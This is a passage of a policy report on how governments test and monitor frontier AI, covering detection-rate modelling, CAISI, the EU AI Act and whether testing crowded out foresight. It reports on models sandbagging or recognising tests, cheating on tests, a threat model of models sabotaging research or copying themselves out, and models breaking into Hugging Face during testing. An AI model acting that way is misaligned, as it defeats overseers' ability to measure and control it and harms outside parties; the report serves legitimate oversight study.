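Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out mathematically how testers can fall behind. They put all dangerous abilities on a single scale and assume that the best AI systems climb it over time. Testers can't see the systems' true level, so they run tests at various points on the scale and take the highest level at which a system has passed as their estimate. In the model, no system passes a test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

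Tests at each level have a sensitivity, which is the rate at which they detect an ability that is really there. If the sensitivity is the same number *k* at every level, the chance that testers have failed to notice that a system crossed a danger threshold is

*e*^(−*k* × distance past the threshold)

In the main simulation, systems gain one point per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the danger threshold is 5. Bova and colleagues compare two groups of testers, one with tests four times as sensitive as the other's. The results match a *k* of 2 for the better testers and 0.5 for the weaker ones. When systems are one point past the threshold, the better testers have an 86% chance of having noticed and the weaker ones 39%. At two points past it, the chances are 98% and 63%.

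The testers' estimate can be biased below the true level. With constant sensitivity, the shortfall settles at about 1/*k*, which is half a point for the better testers and two points for the weaker ones. Testers can also detect the crossing late or miss it entirely. Bova and colleagues varied where the testers had good tests and recorded how often the testers missed the crossing and how late they noticed it.

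| Where the tests are good | Better testers: chance of missing | Better testers: average delay | Weaker testers: chance of missing | Weaker testers: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every level | almost none | 0.5 steps | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Only up to level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps | 40% | 1.27 steps |
| Only up to level 6, with the threshold above 6 | over 80% | about 1 step | over 80% | about 1 step |

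The average delay can mislead because it counts only the crossings that testers eventually notice. When the weaker testers lose their high-level tests, their average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but they become four times as likely to miss the crossing.

A step in this model has no fixed length in months. If one point on the scale equaled one doubling of the time horizon, the weaker testers, who fall two points short, would measure an AI model's eight-hour time horizon as two hours. At 4.7 months per doubling, every date they forecast would be more than nine months too late.

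AISI's cyber tasks in May 2026 resembled the second row of the table, with plenty of short tasks and only six that took eight hours or more. Harder tests could help, but the simulations show that relying on them too heavily also causes problems. Testers with good tests only at the high levels noticed the crossing about one step later than those who covered every level well, and until then their estimates were too low to warn them that it was coming. When testers put everything into tests just ahead of the current frontier, their estimates fell further behind over time. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the frontier and tests of more severe dangers, and starting early, because testers who start late need more money in less time.

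In a simulation of competition between companies, developers pay for good tests at first and then cut back as the pressure to release grows. The early tests keep the estimate accurate until systems pass the highest level those tests cover, and then the estimate's shortfall grows suddenly. By that point people may have learned to trust the estimates. This is an argument for public funding, since a government institute can keep paying for hard tests when companies would rather not.

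The percentages come from invented sensitivities, so officials shouldn't apply them to a real institute. Bova and colleagues examined published tests by METR and the evaluation company Apollo Research and found that it would be hard to work out real sensitivities from them. They also admit that their assumptions are strong. Real tests sometimes raise false alarms, and dangers don't all fall on one scale. METR's results for GPT-5 illustrate the second problem. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so length alone doesn't determine how hard a task is for a model.

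Sensitivity could also drop if models learned to do badly on purpose in tests. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for the Trends Report and found no model that reasoned about holding back, although a few noticed that they were in a test and behaved differently. In AISI's experiments, models could hold back when told to, and staff found this harder to detect on more complex tasks. So far, holding back looks like a smaller source of error than token limits and a shortage of long tasks, but it could make results misleading without any visible sign.

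### What a series of tests misses

Test charts include only the models that somebody has tested. Running a model six times on each task should take METR about a day, but breakdowns and checks for cheating usually extend this to at least one to two weeks. In May 2026 its chart had no result for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Only OpenAI's models have attempted the AI Security Institute's hardest network so far, although its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other companies' models.

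The models that companies keep to themselves are a bigger gap. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. A series ordered by release date therefore lags behind the strongest models. If the best model has been in internal use for three months, the health ministry's 14 months are really 11.

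Staff also tend to write tests for dangers they have already thought of. Giving models more freedom partly gets around this. In Zero Energy, which had no planted route, the two Astra models surprised AISI with new techniques. But the test could still only reveal new ways of breaking into a network. AISI found an unexpected harm of another kind by watching people, and testing the model would not have revealed it. During an outage at Character.AI, which offers AI companions, posts in a large online community for its users rose to more than 30 times the normal rate, and many users described anxiety or lost sleep.

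Test results also don't show why models are improving. The Trends Report credits better methods, more and better data, more compute and better tools around the models, but scores can't separate these. This matters for forecasts because the formula assumes that whatever has driven progress will continue. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's directors said shortages of compute and new training data could slow AI development. Officials who followed chip sales and data centres might notice a shortage early, whereas tests would reveal it only when new models turned out less capable than the trend predicted.

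A rising test score also doesn't show how people use an ability or what harm follows. AISI found that larger models are more persuasive, and that 32% of UK chatbot users, about 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election issues in the week before the 2024 general election. But in an AISI experiment, chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost exactly the same amount. Other studies have found that AI can increase belief in false claims, so it is still unclear whether chatbots leave the public less informed, and more tests of persuasiveness wouldn't settle that.

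The most persistent problem is that models catch up with the tests. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, which was solved at the first attempt, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

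The doubling time shows why this keeps happening. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in the five months staff take to build a test. To stay hard for a year after that, the test would need to be about 12 times as long as anything models can manage when work begins. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, that means a task of roughly 144 hours, or more than three weeks of an expert's working time. AISI would also need to pay several experts to attempt the task, or else guess how long it takes. In May, it had only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, none of which would take an expert more than 12 hours.

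## How do the United States, the EU and other governments divide the work?

AISI gets most of its trend data by running similar tests on one model after another. Other governments combine testing and trend monitoring differently. The US institute tests Chinese models partly to measure how far they trail American ones. The EU has written both jobs into one law, which also lets officials fine companies. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France have institutes with few or no powers of their own.

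### What the US institute is for

The Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. The official remit, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, gives it these main tasks:

- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
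- to assess what American and "adversary" AI systems can do, how widely people have adopted foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI;
- to look for weaknesses in adversaries' systems, such as backdoors (hidden ways to control them), and for foreign influence through those systems;
- to help industry write voluntary standards, and to oppose foreign rules that it considers burdensome for American technology.

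Assessing adoption and competition is trend monitoring because it can't be done by examining a single model. But CAISI's remit doesn't include measuring how Americans use AI or how much harm it causes. The Census Bureau's survey of firms covers part of this. The Biden-era requirement to report large training runs, which would have supplied data on compute, has lapsed.

CAISI's own priorities are similar. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, listed five, of which only tracking competition with China involves monitoring a trend. The other four are spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries.

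The centre's latest name change hasn't changed its job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, but with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name probably follows from a September 2026 order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in official communications. For now, the order defines the term as the same technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

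### Testing a Chinese model to track a rival

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as NIST explained when the centre released its first study of the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. In May 2026, CAISI evaluated a newer open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to find out how good it was and how many months China was behind (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on nine benchmarks in five fields: computer security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to these benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Two were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its set-up.

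It then put all the scores on one scale with a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks and converted the estimates to points. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI plotted the points against the models' release dates, with one trend line for the United States and one for China.

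| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cyber challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| School mathematics competition | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Overall points | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

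CAISI concluded that the model from China's DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months before it. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months older. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On school mathematics, the three models are nearly tied because all score close to full marks, so relying on such benchmarks makes any gap look small.

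The American government has an interest in finding that America leads, which could bias CAISI's evaluation. Choosing the benchmarks in advance reduces that risk, but CAISI still decided which ones to use and gave each of the five fields equal weight. The gap would have been smaller if mathematics had counted for more.

A second assessment shows how rough the estimated gap in months is. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, which another Chinese company had released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In computer security it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. The overall gap is two months shorter than the spring estimate, but this is weak evidence that China is catching up, because the two Chinese models scored within about two percentage points of each other,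 close to the margin of error, on the seven benchmarks outside computer security that both were tested on. The four-month gap in computer security is more useful, since it is close to what AISI found for an open-weight model on short cyber tasks.

CAISI needed no agreement with either company because both had published their models' weights, so staff could run the models on rented cloud computers. A government institute can therefore test open-weight models as freely as it can monitor them, though only after release. The GLM-5.2 assessment also includes economic data, such as Z.ai's revenue, which had doubled every year since 2022 to reach $105 million in 2025, but it has no section on how many people or firms use the model.

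The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined CAISI in assessing a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to AISI's summary of the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 trailed the leading American models.

### Testing American models, mostly in private

To test American models, CAISI depends on the companies that make them. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to earlier agreements with other developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. CAISI's 2025 remit referred to unclassified tests, but the new agreements also allow testing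 in classified settings, with specialists from other parts of government.

The public has seen little of this work. Later in May, White House officials had CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements, and in June administration officials told it to stop publishing model assessments, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

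NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, the July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and a later assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. But every model assessment on the list since June is of a Chinese model. The most recent pre-deployment reports on American models are the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Since then, CAISI has published results for American models mainly as points of comparison, as when the GLM-5.2 assessment included Claude Mythos Preview's scores.

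CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP puts that at about an eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart. A bill that had passed a House committee unanimously by July would have given the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that more money would help, because companies pay people who can test models much more.

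AP also reports that CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting in April, that his replacement resigned a few months later, and that the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

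CAISI may lack attention more than anything else. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but the commentary argues that its results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers fought over. Neither the companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to CAISI. The United States therefore has capable testers, but their results are only weakly linked to government decisions. A new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to recommend what the government should do, including how it should review companies' reports of breaches.

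### The EU puts both jobs in one law

The EU's AI Act requires much of what the US and UK institutes obtain by agreement. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of the chips in the earlier worked example would reach that total in about 33 days. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

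The second condition gives officials early notice, because companies reserve computing power well before a large run. If a developer knows on the first day of a 90-day run that it will cross the threshold, and then spends a month preparing the model for release, the Commission should hear about the model at least 106 days before the public gets it. That is less than the five months Mulani and Whittlestone's scheme would have given British officials, but much more than the week or two testers often get.

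The Act also requires developers to keep records of each model's design, number of parameters, training compute and training time, and to give them on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Developers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents. If the office collected these records in the same way each year, it would have better data on compute over time than satellite photographs could provide. The public would see less of this data, because the Act protects trade secrets and the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish need not include compute.

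Compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities. GPT-5, for example, outperformed a model that probably used more compute. The EU AI Act lets the Commission classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, taking into account its benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

Under EU law, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but the Commission hasn't classified it. The alert must give the facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. A trend that worries the panel can therefore lead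 to a test, which neither US nor UK law provides for.

The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since August 2026. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU still does less testing than these powers suggest. The Act doesn't require officials to test every new model before release. Developers must evaluate their own models, and the Commission steps in when their documents don't settle whether they have complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's preamble exempts some models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, but not those with systemic risk. A leading developer that kept its best model for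 its own research would therefore probably have to notify the Commission.

The EU's AI Office does not have a large testing laboratory. In 2024 the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, but they also work on promoting AI and on the rest of the AI Act. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help assessing risks such as cyber-attacks, loss of control and biological weapons.

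### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, soon after the UK and the US. All three started as government bodies with technical staff and no power to regulate. Japan's institute is based in a public agency for information technology and works with several ministries. Its early publications were guides to evaluation and red-teaming that companies could use themselves.

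Japan has put trend monitoring into law and left testing voluntary. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires the government to collect information on AI research and use at home and abroad, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and use what it learns to advise companies. The Act has no penalties. The monitoring duty is close to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will collect the information in a common format.

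South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis. The Act also requires developers of systems above a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, to identify and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and report on this work to the science ministry. Fines under the Act reach only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so the ministry depends on companies' willingness to comply.

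Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, in 2024. It has no regulatory powers and has put much of its effort into joint tests with other countries. France relied even more on existing bodies. Its national institute for AI evaluation and security, announced in early 2025, has no legal identity of its own and coordinates four of them, including the state cyber security agency and a national testing laboratory.

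### What the institutes do together

The international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. By the end of 2025 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The AI Security Institute describes the change as a commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven methods.

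Members mostly work on testing methods. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see how much differences in method affected the results. In 2025, a larger group checked two open models for harmful answers in ten languages, and another exercise covered AI agents. Each exercise needed only models that anyone could download, so no member had to share a company's secrets.

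In April 2026, after other governments had shown interest in AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, Britain's technology secretary said the UK would publish good practice on evaluation at the network's July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Members met in Seoul in July to continue the work. Agreed methods would let an institute in Tokyo add its results to a series begun in London, which could spare small institutes from repeating each other's tests. The network's joint exercises so far have been separate studies of different questions, so they don't form such a series.

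The table compares the arrangements. Its figures for the EU and South Korea are plans from 2024, and the figure for Singapore is the host centre's funding when it opened in 2022.

| Body | Legal powers | Model testing | Trend monitoring | Staff or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | None; access is voluntary | Before and after release | Repeated tests, surveys of use | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff |
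| US: CAISI | None; access is voluntary | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026, mostly unpublished | Competition with China, foreign adoption | $10 million a year |
| EU: AI Office | Can demand documents, evaluate, restrict and fine | When investigating; developers test their own models | Compute notices, incident reports, expert alerts | More than 140 staff planned, for all its work |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | None | Guides for companies, joint tests | A duty of the government as a whole | No budget in its founding announcement |
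| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | None; the science ministry enforces the law | Research and joint tests | Developers report to the ministry | About 30 staff planned |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | None | Research and joint tests | No specific duty | S$50 million for the host centre |
| France: national institute | None | Through four existing bodies | No specific duty | No separate budget at launch |

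## Did testing crowd out foresight?

The UK is the best place to look for an answer, because ministers planned both kinds of work in 2023 and then gave testing much more money. People who say testing crowded out foresight may mean that it took money and staff that monitoring would otherwise have had, that it narrowed what governments thought about, or that it left them unprepared for dangers that arise before a model's release. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a government could fully fund both testing and monitoring and still be unprepared when thieves copy an unreleased model.

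Critics have said that testing narrowed the agenda and comes too late. Nobody prominent seems to have claimed that a specific monitoring team lost money and staff so that AISI could grow. A House of Lords committee came closest to making that claim.

### Money and staff

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, reviewed the department's progress on the White Paper's central functions. In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, a director at Ofcom, the communications regulator, had told the committee he was still unclear what "shape" the functions would take. The department said they had 23 staff, 10 evaluating risk and 13 working on analysis, delivery and coordination with regulators. The committee called the pace "inadequate" and wrote that the slowness "reflects prioritisation choices".

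That phrase is much weaker than a claim that testing took resources from monitoring. The committee did not say what ministers had put first instead, and it cited no post or budget that had moved to AISI. It was writing mainly about the teams meant to support regulators. Donelan (2024), replying as technology secretary in April, said her department had set up risk assessment and monitoring first and would formally establish coordination between regulators next. She was defending her own record, but the staffing fits her account, since ten people were already working on risk when regulators still didn't know what the coordination teams would look like.

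AISI's funding seems to have been new money. Donelan counted £100 million of investment in the institute, and the UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024) gives a figure of £400 million to the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the six financial years from April 2024, £400 million would be about £67 million a year, close to the £66 million the institute now reports. Today's budget is therefore about what ministers promised at the start, so there is no need to suppose that they later took money from other AI work to pay for it.

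New money can still crowd out monitoring if ministers could have spent part of it there. But more risk staff would have been cheap. At a guess of £100,000 each per year including overheads, another 20 would have cost £2 million a year, or 3% of AISI's annual budget. AISI had not used up the money, so if the unit stayed small, ministers or officials probably didn't want it larger.

Skilled people are harder to find than money. AISI had about two dozen researchers in February 2024, and the department's ten risk staff were a little under half that number. By June 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, so the department would have needed about 40 risk staff to keep the same ratio. There seems to be no public count of the risk staff after the one the committee obtained.

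However, many of the risk staff were not people AISI would have hired as testers. Donelan described a mix of policy officials, lawyers, economists, data scientists, machine learning experts and engineers. A unit like that competes with AISI mainly for machine learning experts and engineers, and perhaps data scientists. A government that wanted better figures on how hospitals and firms use AI could have hired survey statisticians and economists without taking anyone away from testing.

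### The missing warning signs

The committee also found a gap in what the government was watching for. It thought large language models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe within three years, but that nobody could rule it out. It used the government's own scale of risks, on which a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths or damage of tens of billions of pounds. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that officials understood the warning signs for pandemics but that for AI catastrophes "we do not have that spelled out".

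In a pandemic, officials can track hospital admissions and decide beforehand at what number they will act. For AI, they would need something to measure, a consistent way to measure it, and a level that triggers a decision. For example, they might regularly test what share of untrained people can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, and agree on the share at which they would tighten controls on laboratory supplies.

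McLean said that describing such dangers and how to measure them was part of AISI's work. As chief scientific adviser, she led the Government Office for Science, which publishes the government's guides to foresight, but she looked to the testing institute for the warning signs. The committee also looked to AISI. It called the gap an "intelligence blind spot" and recommended that AISI publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and of the warning indicators, and then plan how to reduce the risks. The peers also wanted the institute to find ways to identify and track openly available models after release, which is trend monitoring.

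The peers had asked for indicators to watch, but Donelan did not mention them in her single answer to the committee's 14 findings and recommendations on risk. She described a register of AI risks, AISI's growing ability to evaluate models, and the international report that Yoshua Bengio was leading, which reviewed existing research. This exchange is the best evidence that ministers treated testing as a substitute for foresight.

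Nobody knew how to write good indicators at the time, though. OpenAI told the committee that scientific measurement of frontier risks was "still nascent". John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, said engineers could not yet analyse language models for faults as they do aircraft software, and wanted research on this to be a priority. Donelan could still have said in April 2024 who would develop reliable indicators and by when.

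The government had also done some foresight. For the Bletchley summit, the Government Office for Science prepared scenarios of how frontier AI might develop by 2030. The government also published an assessment of the security risks of generative AI up to 2025, cited by the Lords committee, which judged that AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by then. That was reasonable, since no model completed AISI's simulated network attack until April 2026, and AISI had given that model access to the network. But the forecast ended just before the ability appeared. An indicator that officials updated every few months would have shown it approaching.

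AISI provided something like this in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 22 months after the committee asked for it, so by then testing had produced some of the foresight the peers found missing. Officials still have to decide how far a trend must rise before they act.

### What became of the Central AI Risk Function

According to Donelan, the ten risk staff worked in the Central AI Risk Function, which was meant to give government a single view of the risks from AI, from misuse and bias to catastrophe, and to coordinate departments' efforts to reduce them. The unit ran the AI Risk Register and was working with the Cabinet Office to keep it consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's main confidential ranking of threats. The Lords committee had asked for a published register. Donelan promised to consult on the unit's risk framework that spring but did not promise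 to publish the register, so outsiders cannot easily check how good the unit's monitoring was or whether it continued.

The unit still existed around the start of 2025. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes it as working with AISI and helping departments make AI-related risks less likely and less harmful.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed both bodies. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI, AI strategy and responsibility for AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce would drive overall strategy. The announcement did not mention the Central AI Risk Function, which may have moved with AI strategy, joined AISI or closed.

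AISI had taken on some similar work by then. It had a Risk Assessment Team, and GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at the institute who had helped prepare the government for risks from advanced AI. If AISI did absorb the unit's job, the government may have at least as many people working on future risks as before. But they would be working to AISI's list of subjects, which, unlike the register, leaves out bias.

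The reorganisation is a more obvious threat to monitoring than testing is. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop wrote for the Institute for Government, a think tank, that the old department could consider AI "in the round". She warned that restructuring costs money and reduces productivity, and that the new AI minister's responsibilities were split between two departments. Testers who change employer can test the next model much as before, but a register or data series loses much of its value if staff stop updating it for a year or change its definitions.

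### What governments thought about

Six months after the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) called model evaluation the "dominant approach" among AI security institutes. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on evaluations, many of whom thought current practice was "better suited to the interests of companies than publics or regulators".

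One argument is that large technology companies have commercial reasons to evaluate how well their models perform and to look for failures that would embarrass them. Harms that build up slowly or fall on people who never use the product get less attention. Government testers depend on those companies for access, which limits the tests they can run.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described the same pressure two years later in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Because companies give access voluntarily, he said, testers "have to stay on their good side". But AISI has repeatedly published results that companies would not have chosen to publish, including how quickly its staff broke through the companies' safeguards. Companies probably influence what testers have the time and access to study more than they influence what testers report.

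The Ada Lovelace Institute's deeper objection was that safety depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. Regulators can test a medicine because they know roughly who will take it, at what dose and for what illness, but a language model may end up in thousands of products. If a council used one to summarise social workers' notes, the model might pass every test on weapons and hacking and still leave out a neighbour's report of shouting, and a tired manager might not check the original. To find such a failure, someone would have to study the summaries, the manager and the office routine together.

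The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted AISI to work with sector regulators on tests of real products, starting perhaps with tools the government itself was trying out. It also wanted legal powers to obtain models and training data and to block dangerous releases. These proposals would have changed the kind of testing done and given it legal force. Two months later the institute published a longer study, *Under the radar?* (2024), based on a literature review and interviews with developers, testing companies, academics and civil society groups. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the researchers found evaluations useful but not enough on their own, and said governments should use them alongside other tools. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reports that they considered the evaluation of advanced AI an urgent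 priority, so they were not asking governments to test less.

The Lords committee made a different complaint about narrowness, that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The peers wanted more effort on commercial opportunities and on harms already happening, and thought wider fears about human extinction were exaggerated. In the same report they called for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models, so they were not objecting to testing. Stowell (2024), who chaired the committee, dated the shift to between April 2023 and January 2024. According to the UK Parliament transcript of a hearing, she had earlier suggested to the AI minister that the emphasis moved towards safety and risk once the Frontier AI Taskforce existed. The UK government (2024) maintained in May that its approach was balanced.

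Worry about catastrophe grew in the spring of 2023, before the testing institute existed, and was one reason ministers set it up. So testing may be more a result of the narrower agenda than its cause. The institute's change of name in 2025 also suggests this. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who called the change a "significant narrowing of focus", because the institute would no longer deal with bias. Ministers dropped the subject even though testers can measure bias, as AISI had done in its early exercise on career advice.

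Testing probably did shape how governments cooperate. Reviewing its first year, the AI Safety Institute said there had been "no playbook" for such a body, and it put evaluations at the centre of its work. Other governments then set up their own institutes, and when the institutes began to work together, they mostly compared testing methods. They could have agreed on a common survey of AI use or a shared format for reporting incidents, which even a country with no access to unreleased models could have joined. This is the clearest case of testing crowding out attention to monitoring, although institutes with technical staff would naturally start with a technical subject.

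### Dangers that arise before release

METR earns its reputation by testing models, so its objection to relying on pre-deployment tests deserves particular attention. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, says in its subtitle that such testing is "not an adequate framework for AI risk management". Testing before sale works for products that mainly endanger the customer, such as cars and toys. An unsold car in a factory harms nobody outside it, but a powerful model can cause harm while it is still inside the company:

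- Thieves could steal the model's trained parameters. After training, a company can stop using a model without removing this danger, because the files still exist.
- Employees could misuse it in secret, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model could pursue goals its developers didn't intend. It might sabotage research, copy itself out of the company's computers or manipulate people into helping it. METR thinks this could happen even during training.

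Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and its staff start using it that day. Government testers receive it on 15 May, and the public on 1 June. For 75 of the 92 days before release, no outsider has examined the model. Doubling the testers' time from 17 days to 34 would still leave 58 days without outside scrutiny. A theft during those days would do as much damage as one after release, and possibly more, because nobody outside the company would know what the thieves had.

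METR wanted companies to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, to forecast what their next models would be able to do, and not to build a model they couldn't handle safely. It also asked for better security, closer monitoring of models inside the company, and more openness about how companies make these decisions, including stronger whistleblower protection. The public would also benefit from knowing about new abilities. People who know that a company has a system for making lifelike fake photographs can be suspicious of photographs, even if the public version refuses to make them.

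Most of this is testing, security and disclosure, done sooner. Forecasting matters most for theft, because good security can take longer to build than a test takes to run. A company that discovers a dangerous ability on the day training ends already has a model worth stealing. If it had predicted the ability six months earlier, it could have strengthened its defences first or put off the training run. Forecasts are much less useful against a model with unintended goals, because a trend in ability gives little idea of how a particular model will behave. To find that out, someone has to watch the model while it works.

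METR conceded that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as outsiders using a model to commit cybercrime or learn how to make weapons. It called such testing "likely a necessary measure" but argued that the other measures were "much more neglected". It named AISI among the evaluators that had concentrated on testing before release, but it addressed its recommendations mainly to companies. It did not claim that testing had used up money or staff that governments would have spent on foresight.

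Events in 2026 confirmed the warning. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He thought a capable model with the wrong goals would already do damage during training or the developer's own tests. Some evaluators now want outside testing to begin during training.

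METR had publicly described this type of danger 18 months before the Hugging Face attack. Any company or government that took the argument seriously had enough reason to isolate its test systems properly, even though METR did not predict the target or the date. A larger foresight unit would have helped only if somebody had acted on its warnings.

### Less time for each model

If testing does crowd out other work, it most likely does so inside an institute, when staff who could build long-running measurements have to rush to finish the next test. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that companies were giving them days with a model instead of weeks. Several testing organisations often have to share one connection to the model, so they reach its usage limit before they finish. Some models also cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested, so the results need more checking.

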